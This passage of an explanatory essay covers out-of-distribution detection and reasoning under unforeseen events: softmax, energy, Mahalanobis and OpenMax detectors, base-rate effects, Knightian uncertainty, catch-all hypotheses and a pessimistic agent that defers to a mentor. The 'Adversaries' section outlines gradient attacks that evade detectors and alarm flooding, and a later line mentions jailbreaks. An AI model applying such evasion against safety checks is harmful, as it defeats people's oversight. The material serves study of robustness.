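| Wolf that looks exactly like a dog | Dog, 0.98 | No | No | Yes |
| Wolf that looks like no listed animal | Deer, 0.976 | Yes | No | Yes |

The dog-like wolf is a new animal, but its photograph looks like the familiar photographs of dogs, so a detector that sees only the pixels cannot flag it without also flagging the dogs. The rangers want an alarm for both wolves and none for the deer in the snow, but a perfect detector of unusual images would flag that deer and miss the dog-like wolf.

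### What a standard network can flag

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a simple detector that flags an input as unfamiliar when a standard network's top softmax probability is low. The table gives some of their results. In the last row, the network was labelling the parts of speech of single words.

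| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Average confidence on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 65% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |

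The digit network was 91% confident on average about pure noise, which makes no sense as a probability. Its confidence still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even more confident about the digits.

Softmax confidence also detected the network's errors on familiar test images, with an AUROC of 0.97 for digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. A low score can therefore mean either that the input is unfamiliar or that it is familiar but hard.

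*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that widens the gap in softmax scores between familiar and unfamiliar images. In the paper's headline result, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the plain softmax baseline as hard to beat consistently.

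One reason is that many elaborate detectors had been compared with badly trained baselines. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on some classes of a data set and tested whether they could detect the others. Across the standard benchmarks, the correlation between a network's accuracy on the known classes and its AUROC for detecting new ones was 0.95. Across different architectures on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

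Experiments that changed the training gave more direct evidence than a correlation alone that better training helps. On a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, longer training, stronger data augmentation and similar measures raised the softmax baseline's AUROC from 0.577 to 0.827. Two specialised methods had scored 0.793 and 0.782, and the second reached 0.825 with the same improvements.

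So the claim is false as stated, but a weaker version holds. A standard network's confidence is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the input is familiar, and the network can fail to detect any new object whose features match those of a known class.

### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, or logits, so the obvious fix is to use the logits directly. Vaze and colleagues used the highest logit and raised the AUROC on that benchmark slightly further, to 0.830. On a version of CIFAR-10 with six known and four unknown classes, the AUROC rose more, from 0.901 to 0.936.

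The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses all the scores together. If fₖ(x) is the score for class k, the energy is

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(fₖ(x))

High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. A photograph of a deer with scores of 6, 2 and 1 has an energy of −6.02. Another photograph, with scores of 0, −4 and −5, has the same softmax output, 0.976 for deer, but an energy of −0.02, so a threshold of −3 would separate the two. If the engineer has some unfamiliar images in advance, further training can widen the gap by raising their energy and lowering that of familiar images, as *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) explains.

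Dietterich (2024), in the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, argues that objects from new classes, such as a wolf, get low scores because networks detect the absence of familiarity rather than novelty itself. Training pushes images of known classes outwards from the centre of the feature space, while most images of new classes stay near the centre because they activate fewer of the learned features. To check this, he and a colleague blurred only the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed. As the hypothesis predicts, most of the top score for new objects came from features that respond to something on the object and count in favour of the top-scoring class.

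This makes some failures predictable. An elephant with wings still gets a high elephant score because the wings don't lower it. An ordinary deer half hidden behind a tree shows fewer familiar features, so it may be wrongly flagged as unlike the training data. A wolf passes as a deer if its legs, coat and outline activate enough of the features the network learned from deer.

### Distance in feature space

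A detector that measures distance could in principle notice the wings. The Mahalanobis detector takes the features from the layer before the scores, averages them for each class, and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest average:

d²(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance of the features, which adjusts for how much each one normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 across deer photographs. An input that is 2 units from the deer average has a squared distance of 1 if the difference is entirely in the first feature, and 16 if it is entirely in the second.

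Like posterior networks, the method needs features that separate the new class from the old ones, but training does nothing to favour such features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to sort photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The detector could miss the rangers' wolf among foxes for much the same reason.

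Li and colleagues separate this problem from a second one by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. If even the oracle misclassifies some of them, they argue, no detector that uses those features can do better. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't, but the comparison is still useful. On ImageNet, the oracle was imperfect for the harder unfamiliar images, and the Mahalanobis detector performed much worse than the oracle.

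Much of the shortfall came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar images will appear. Distance also did badly in an earlier test reported by Dietterich. With 80 of CIFAR-100's classes known and 20 new, two general-purpose outlier detectors applied to the features had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44, compared with 0.72 for the highest score.

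Distance-aware networks try to prevent the overlap during training. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) is the best-known example. It restricts the layers so that, for any two inputs x and x′ with features h(x) and h(x′),

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit is meant to stop the network from giving different images the same features, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in an image from changing its features much. After training, DDU fits a Gaussian to each class's features and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. It uses the entropy of the softmax output to measure aleatoric uncertainty, so a single network provides separate measures of how unusual an input is and how uncertain the prediction is.

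Manchingal and colleagues cite evidence that restrictions of this kind do not effectively improve detection or calibration. One reason to expect this is that a network that condenses 150,000 pixel values into 512 features cannot satisfy the lower limit for every pair of inputs. Another is that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of difference between animals. Images of the same deer in sun and in shade may be further apart than images of a deer and a wolf in the same light.

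### Density of whole images

Another approach trains a generative model, instead of a classifier, on the familiar photographs to estimate the density p(x) of any image x. It flags images with low density as unfamiliar. This can fail, because generative models have sometimes given unfamiliar images higher densities than familiar ones.

Bad models are only part of the explanation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model, with mean 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855 as a detector, because it also flags familiar values near −2. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity makes it fit the data very badly but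 raises the AUROC to 0.921, because it then flags only high values.

The same thing happened with real features. They fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a trained network, then made the fit steadily worse by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix, and detection improved at every step.

An input can also have high density without being typical. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it. Similarly, a blank grey image could have a higher density than any photograph in the training set, even though the camera that took the photographs has never produced such an image.

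### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on extra images from outside the known classes and penalises it for confidence about them. The loss is

L = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[CE(f(x′), uniform)]

where CE is cross-entropy, x′ is an outlier, "uniform" is an equal probability for every class and α sets the weight of the penalty. Prior networks, the evidential method that trains on outliers, rest on the same idea.

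Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, using photographs of other objects as outliers. The network detected new classes better on most benchmarks, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But its accuracy on altered images of the known classes was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training. For the rangers, this training might improve detection of wolves but lead to more mistakes about deer in the snow.

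An engineer can instead add "other" to the class list and label the outliers with it. In a small test, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in "other", since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### OpenMax

OpenMax replaces softmax in an already trained network and adds an "unknown" class without training on outliers. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced it for open-set recognition, which means sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those that belong to none.

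1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training photographs that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those photographs lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.
3. For a new photograph, rank the classes by score. For each of the top α classes, use the fitted distribution to compute W, which is near 0 for an ordinary distance from the class average and near 1 for an extreme one.
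4. Multiply the score of the class ranked i by 1 − W · (α − i)/α, and add whatever this removes to a new score for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the photograph if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

(The formula printed in the paper has the complement of W in its place, which would penalise the most typical inputs most. The accompanying text calls for the cumulative probability, so this is presumably a slip.)

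Suppose deer have average scores of 12, 2 and 1 for deer, fox and badger, and the wolf has scores of 6, 2 and 1. Few training deer were that far from the average, so W is 0.9 for deer, and it is 1 for fox. With α = 3, the deer score is multiplied by 0.4 and the fox score by 0.667. The badger score stays the same because it ranks last.

| | Deer | Fox | Badger | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 6 | 2 | 1 | – |
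| Softmax | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 | – |
| Revised score | 2.40 | 1.33 | 1 | 4.27 |
| OpenMax | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

OpenMax rejects this wolf because its scores are unusually low for a deer. A wolf with scores near 12, 2 and 1 would pass.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from categories that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but get high confidence from networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It failed mostly on close relatives of known classes. For example, it accepts a new species of shark because the new shark produces much the same scores as the known ones. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) also notes that OpenMax does not improve the features it relies on.

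The method still relies on some outliers, because its inventors recommend tuning the settings on a sample of them. For example, when the Weibull distribution was fitted to more than 20 distances, the method rejected more unknown images but also more familiar ones. Biologists face the same problem as the rangers, and *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) applies OpenMax to images of plankton.

### Near and far

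Researchers call unfamiliar data "far" if they differ greatly from the known classes and "near" if they resemble them. Vaze and colleagues built benchmarks that control how closely the unfamiliar data resemble the known classes, for instance by comparing birds on 312 labelled attributes such as bill shape. The table gives the AUROC of the highest score.

| Known classes | Less similar new classes | More similar new classes |
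|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| 50 aircraft models | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 | 0.728 |

Similarity mattered far more than variety. On ImageNet, testing with 10,000 new classes instead of 1,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006.

Newer architectures have not closed the gap, which Lafage and colleagues also found in vision transformers. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more varied pre-training help, but slowly. Their oracle had an error of more than 5% on near images even for a very large vision transformer pre-trained on images from the internet, and the best actual detector did worse.

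Dietterich describes a project from around 2010 that identified 54 kinds of freshwater insects from photographs, with about 90% accuracy, to assess the health of streams. But the United States has about 1,200 such species. The detector for new classes had an equal error rate of 20%, meaning that when its threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, it missed a fifth of the new kinds and rejected a fifth of the known ones. He concluded that the classifier was unusable until someone solved the problem of new classes.

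### Whether detectors ask the wrong question

Li and colleagues think that these errors have a common cause, which is that the detectors don't test whether the input came from a different source. A detector based on scores tests whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and one based on features tests whether the input's features are far from the training features.

A network can be unsure about an ordinary image and confident about an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network is rightly unsure which label applies. Detectors based on scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The networks were as confident on unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as on ordinary photographs, and the detectors did no better than chance. Averaged over 14 models trained on ImageNet, such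 detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

They extend the argument to Bayesian methods and ensembles. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior over the parameters shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though wolves still exist. In their experiment with a last-layer Laplace approximation, detection got worse as the training set grew. But this depends on the model. Izmailov and colleagues found that no amount of similar data contains information about some weights, so the posterior need not shrink everywhere. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel also stays uncertain far from its data, however many observations it has. So the objection is strong against a Bayesian last layer but weaker against Bayesian methods in general.

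A detector can measure the wrong thing and still often classify inputs correctly. The AUROCs of 0.9 on far data are real, and Li and colleagues do not dispute them. But their argument means we cannot be confident that a detector that did well on one kind of unfamiliar data will do well on the next. They propose estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this requires some assumption about that distribution, which the rangers do not have.

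### What a detector can learn from familiar data

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector as its sample grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

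Detection is not learnable if all combinations are allowed, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may then overlap, as the dogs and the dog-like wolves do. The best decision about a dog-like photograph depends on how common such wolves are, which can't be learned from photographs of dogs. Two valleys with identical training sets could therefore require opposite decisions.

Even without any overlap, detection is not always learnable. For ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but too large for this result to help the rangers in practice. The paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, including a case that corresponds to far data, and concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

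Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a weaker definition of learnability that lets the necessary sample size differ from case to case. But detection is learnable if the two kinds of input are always more than a known distance τ apart. It is then enough to accept an input only when it lies within τ of some training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the examples fill in the gaps.

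These theorems concern the worst case, so detectors can still do well on benchmarks. The favourable theorem requires a guaranteed gap between deer and everything that is not a deer, and the rangers cannot check that gap for animals they have never photographed.

### One wolf in a thousand photographs

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar photographs, wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one photograph in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 photographs, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of correct alarms is

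95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to under 0.1%.

Published detectors are often much worse than this on near data. When set to catch 95% of the near images, Lafage and colleagues' single vision transformer also flagged 63% of the familiar ones. At those rates, if one photograph in 1,000 showed a wolf, only about one alarm in 660 would be correct.

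The problem does not show up in AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. In one of their tests, where 4.5% of the news stories were on unfamiliar subjects, the AUROC was 0.92 but the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.56.

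An alarm that is right 2% of the time is still informative because it raises the probability of an unfamiliar animal about nineteenfold. Whether a ranger should check depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm missing a wolf would do. A second alarm a moment later adds less information than the first, because the same deer in the same odd light will probably set off the detector again.

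### Adversaries

All these figures are for inputs chosen without regard to the detector, but an adversary looks for inputs that the detector misses. If a detector misses 5% of unfamiliar inputs and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting one through within 14 attempts.

The usual attack on a classifier makes small changes to an image that increase the probability of a chosen wrong class. An attacker who knows the detector can target it too, by adding its score to the loss being minimised and searching for an image with both the wrong label and a low score. Energy and Mahalanobis distance are smooth functions of the image, so the same gradient methods work on them. When gradients are unavailable, the attacker can submit many variants and keep those that pass.

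Bendale and Boult argued that OpenMax makes such attacks harder because an attacker has to imitate the whole pattern of scores as well as the highest one. OpenMax rejected a picture of a hammerhead shark that an attacker had altered so that the network labelled it a scuba diver. They expected it to fail if the attacker aimed for a great white shark instead, since the two sharks have similar patterns. They left adversarial images out of their main tests, saying the result would depend on which images they chose to make. Their fooling images were designed against ordinary networks, so OpenMax's success against them does not show how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it.

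A detector also gives an attacker a new target. The attacker can set off so many false alarms that people stop checking them, which lets a real intruder go unnoticed.

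## Events that no hypothesis in the model describes

A badger at noon may be rare, but the rangers' network has a class for badgers. It has no class for wolves, but the rangers can log a wolf as a new species, and Good–Turing estimates how often new species will appear if the source stays the same. If a software fault makes the camera resend last week's photographs every night, the log will record visits by deer that never happened. The fault itself cannot be logged, even as "other", because every entry is for an animal that has supposedly just walked past the camera.

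An engineer who thinks of this fault can add it to the model as a named rare event. Explanations that nobody has thought of are a harder problem.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires. But nobody could have estimated the probability that someone would invent the wheel, because describing that event would have meant inventing the wheel. That example comes from John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues quote in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025).

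The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. He thought we could treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues answer that a caveman had no basis for estimating the year someone would invent the graphics processor.

Friedman's view is reasonable for events that someone can describe, since we can offer people bets on them and see which odds they accept. The rangers, for example, can bet on a wolf before they have seen one. But the terms of a bet have to describe the event, so the rangers cannot bet on a camera fault that nobody has described, and can at most bet on "something none of us has thought of".

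### Certainty in the least bad hypothesis

A Bayesian who leaves out that last possibility can become certain of something false. Suppose a ranger considers only two hypotheses, that deer make up 60% of sightings or that they make up 80%, and gives each a prior of one half. The true figure is 50%, and 50 of the next 100 sightings are deer. The ratio of the two posteriors is

(0.6⁵⁰ · 0.4⁵⁰) / (0.8⁵⁰ · 0.2⁵⁰) = 1.5⁵⁰ ≈ 640 million

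The ranger is now practically certain of 60%. More sightings only increase this certainty, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses with one another and their probabilities must add up to one. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified when none of them is true. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here the divergence is 0.02 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.22 for the 80% one.

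*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example in which even the best hypothesis in the model is badly wrong. A food inspector tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. She considers that her test strips may be contaminated only after all five tests come out positive. The table assumes equal priors.

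| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen takes precautions | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000000001 |
| Kitchen does not | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Strips are contaminated | 1 | – | 0.9997 |

The inspector had a clue that the model might be missing a hypothesis. Even for a careless kitchen, five positives had a probability of only 0.00032, compared with 0.33 for no positives. The posterior of 0.9999997 doesn't reflect this low probability, because rescaling removes the overall level of the likelihoods, much as softmax removes the overall level of the scores.

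### The catch-all hypothesis

In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the theories considered", and giving it some prior probability. This follows what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and truths.

With a prior of τ for the catch-all, the probability of the evidence E becomes

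P(E) = Σ P(Hᵢ) · P(E | Hᵢ) + τ · x

where x is the probability of E if the catch-all is true. Bayes' rule needs x, but "none of the above" makes no prediction, so x has no definite value. Suppose the inspector sets τ to 0.01. If x is 0, five positives rule out the catch-all. If x is 1, its posterior is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00016), or about 0.98. Her evidence is therefore compatible with almost any degree of belief in an explanation she has not considered.

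She could choose a value for x. If all 32 possible sequences of five results are equally probable under the catch-all, x is 1/32 and the posterior is 0.66. But that assumption turns the catch-all into the specific hypothesis that strips turn positive at random half the time, and contaminated strips don't do that. Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior either, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with him.

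Physicists have used narrower versions. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) adds, for each relevant piece of evidence, the hypothesis that some viable theory other than the two under study explains it. Such a hypothesis has definite implications for the evidence, so it can be compared with the named theories. Someone still has to judge how probable it is that an unknown theory explains the evidence.

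### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the catch-all has no definite numbers, so in their open-minded Bayesianism the inspector normally makes only conditional statements, such as "if one of my two hypotheses is true, the kitchen is almost certainly careless". She can still compare the named hypotheses, because τ and x cancel out of the ratio of any two of their probabilities.

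When she thinks that the strips might be contaminated, she separates that hypothesis from the catch-all, gives it a prior as though she had considered it from the start, and applies Bayes' rule to the five results again. The relative probabilities of the old hypotheses stay the same. If contaminated strips and a careless kitchen have equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable after the update.

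Standard Bayesian updating cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis outside the original set, because that hypothesis effectively has a prior of zero. Even with a positive prior, the hypothesis could gain nothing from evidence already used in updating, although scientists often count old evidence in favour of a new theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour identified this problem of old evidence in 1980.

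The scheme gives no probability that all the inspector's named hypotheses are wrong, and Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation in order to leave room for new ones. She must also decide for herself when to look for another hypothesis, and the set of possible observations stays fixed. The strips can still turn only positive or negative, whereas the rangers' network would need a new kind of label. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) studies an extension of Bayes' rule for evidence that nobody foresaw, and finds that the rule becomes trivial in nearly every case where someone discovers an entirely new dimension of the problem.

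Choosing a prior after seeing the data also encourages hypotheses invented to fit them. The hypothesis "these five dishes test positive and no others will" gives the five results a probability of 1, as contamination does. Ordinary Bayesian learning guarantees that its predictions converge on those of the true hypothesis, if that hypothesis is in the set. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that the scheme loses this guarantee, and they offer a forward-looking version that keeps a form of it. This version neutralises old evidence, so only later observations can support a new hypothesis, and the inspector would have to test more dishes before she could blame the strips.

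*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) takes the opposite approach and includes every reasonable hypothesis from the beginning. Each hypothesis H gets a prior of 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of its shortest description as a computer program. A hypothesis that lists the observed data needs a long program, and every 20 extra bits divide its prior by about a million. In theory, the set includes any hypothesis someone could later propose. But no algorithm can compute K for every hypothesis, so a real system has to use a smaller set and can again leave out the true hypothesis.

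### Lehman and colleagues on machine learning

Lehman and colleagues argue that the standard mathematics of machine learning excludes Knightian uncertainty by assumption. Supervised learning assumes that test data come from the training distribution. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually assumes that the environment stays the same after training. Its standard objective is the expected value of

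G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.00004 as much, so a distant disaster hardly affects training. Most algorithms also treat training episodes as independent, although a robot that wears out its motors in one run starts the next with worn motors. And they usually train a single agent, while a company may deploy hundreds of cars with the same software, which can all fail in the same rare weather.

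Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions. Lehman and colleagues reply that someone still has to specify in advance how the world may vary. Meta-learning, for example, trains an agent to adapt to new tasks, but usually draws those tasks from one fixed distribution. They are largely right about the mathematics, but a system trained under a false assumption may still work when that assumption is violated. Networks trained on independent examples from one source often cope with moderate shifts, and Lehman and colleagues note that language models can learn about Knightian uncertainty from their training data.

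The paper also claims that optimising under closed-world assumptions can make an agent more fragile. Its first example is an aircraft that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination, which saves a little on each normal flight but leaves nothing for an emergency. Its second is the 2007 mortgage crisis, in which models assumed that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment measuring how often it occurs in trained agents.

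Their case against relying on generalisation uses the example of a network that learns to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by cap size and thickness. It then meets an unfamiliar variety whose measurements fall on the edible side. The network recommends eating it, while a sensible forager would leave it alone. A decision theorist could reply that the forager is weighing the possible harm against the benefit. If a meal has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of −1,000, eating is worthwhile only if the mushroom is edible with a probability above 0.999. That rule protects the agent only if the network's confidence drops for the new variety, and standard networks often stay confident about unfamiliar kinds of input.

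Lehman and colleagues use evolution to show that greater robustness is possible. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and outcompeted native species, although they had not evolved there. Lehman and colleagues explain such robustness by four features of evolution:

- It can revise any part of an organism, including how the organism learns.
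- It keeps producing varied ways of living, which amount to bets on the future.
- Each species' adaptations create new problems for others.
- Lineages that fail die out, with no time limit on the test.

They call this "diversify-and-filter". Machine learning mostly relies on "anticipate-and-train", in which engineers collect the situations they can foresee, train one system on them and deploy it.

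The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks, because we notice the mussels that spread and seldom the animals that died in the ballast water. Filtering also protects lineages rather than the individual animals that meet an unexpected event, and no company could let most of its cars crash to find the robust ones. It could filter them in simulation, but an engineer would have to choose the tests. A long record of survival is also good evidence about future shocks only if they resemble past ones; trilobites, for example, flourished for more than 200 million years before they went extinct.

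Evolution shows that robust systems can arise without an explicit theory of probability, but Lehman and colleagues do not recommend ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which usually search for one best solution in a fixed environment. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes up their argument and concludes that adaptation needs both optimisation for well-defined problems and an open-ended search for novelty.

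### How much broad training covers

Broader training data can include many of the events missing from a narrow model's data. A network pre-trained on millions of internet photographs has probably processed many pictures of wolves, so the rangers' wolf would be new only to their three-class network. Engineers can similarly train a robot in simulated worlds with varied lighting, friction and obstacles, hoping that the real world will resemble another such variation.

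Lehman and colleagues concede much of this. They attribute language models' success to extremely broad training data and large networks' ability to generalise, and they accept that many everyday uses may not require a special ability to handle Knightian uncertainty. In January 2025 they cited ARC as evidence of a remaining weakness. ARC is a set of puzzles for which training data should offer little help, and which language models had until recently been unable to solve.

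That evidence was already weakening when they wrote, since models had begun to solve the puzzles, and they acknowledge that the failures of current models keep changing. But a good score on a published test is weak evidence of how a model would handle the next surprise, because developers already know what kind of task to prepare for.

Broad training also cannot include things that do not exist yet. Some of these appear in response to the model itself, such as jailbreaks, prompts that get around its safeguards. Lehman and colleagues suggest using language models to invent unusual training situations, but they acknowledge that this still relies on anticipating situations and training on them. They also suggest ordering training data by date, so that competing models repeatedly face material from after their training.

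### Learning from several sources

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) uses several training sets to infer a credal set of distributions that might produce the data, instead of assuming a single distribution. It then derives bounds on a model's error that generalise the classical bounds for a single distribution. Fabio Cuzzolin of the E-pi project co-wrote the paper.

A convex set is convenient because error rates average. Suppose the rangers' network mislabels 2% of photographs in one valley, 4% in another and 10% in a third. In any mixture of the three, its error rate is a weighted average of these figures, so it cannot exceed 10%. (A full bound must also allow for having only a finite sample from each valley.)

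But the bound covers only distributions inside the set. In a fourth valley where 30% of photographs show wolves, a network without a wolf class gets at least 30% wrong. Sampling more valleys would widen the set, but the rangers cannot tell from the valleys they have sampled whether the next valley's distribution lies inside it.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent to avoid disasters that its designers cannot describe. The agent starts with a prior over many possible models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then prepares the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

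Suppose β is 0.95 and four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. The agent considers the first three, which total 0.98. A bold plan would earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under them, and a cautious plan 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The agent prefers the cautious plan because its worst case is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the bold plan. With β at 0.85, it would consider only the first two models and prefer the bold plan.

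Such an agent would rarely explore, so it can ask a mentor, perhaps a person, to choose an action. It asks when the mentor seems likely to earn considerably more than the worst case of its own plan, or when that worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads earns twice as much, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

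Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent's first destruction of a bridge. Imagine a model μ_E that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, μ_E fits the data exactly as well as the truth does. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models considered, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. With w(μ_E) as the prior probability of this model, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

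1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The designers do not need to know what E is, but β must be extremely high if the prior w(μ_E) is small. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, β = 0.95 gives no guarantee, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the relevant probabilities considerably.

The theorem does not cover disasters that the mentor causes, or floods and other events that the agent cannot prevent. The results about matching the mentor hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes.

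All the guarantees require the true world to be among the agent's models. If it is missing, the agent can become certain of the least bad model, just as a ranger who considers only two figures for the number of deer, both wrong, can become certain of the one that is less wrong. The worst case the agent considers may also be much better than what actually happens. Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption harmless by including a vast class of worlds that programs can approximate, but then no computer could do the calculation. A set small enough to compute with may leave out the real world.

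## Language models that can say they do not know

The rangers' camera network has no output for a wolf because its list of classes is closed, but a language model can write the word. A language model is a network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), adds one token to the text and repeats. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any text the tokens can spell gets some probability, including "a wolf" and "I don't know".

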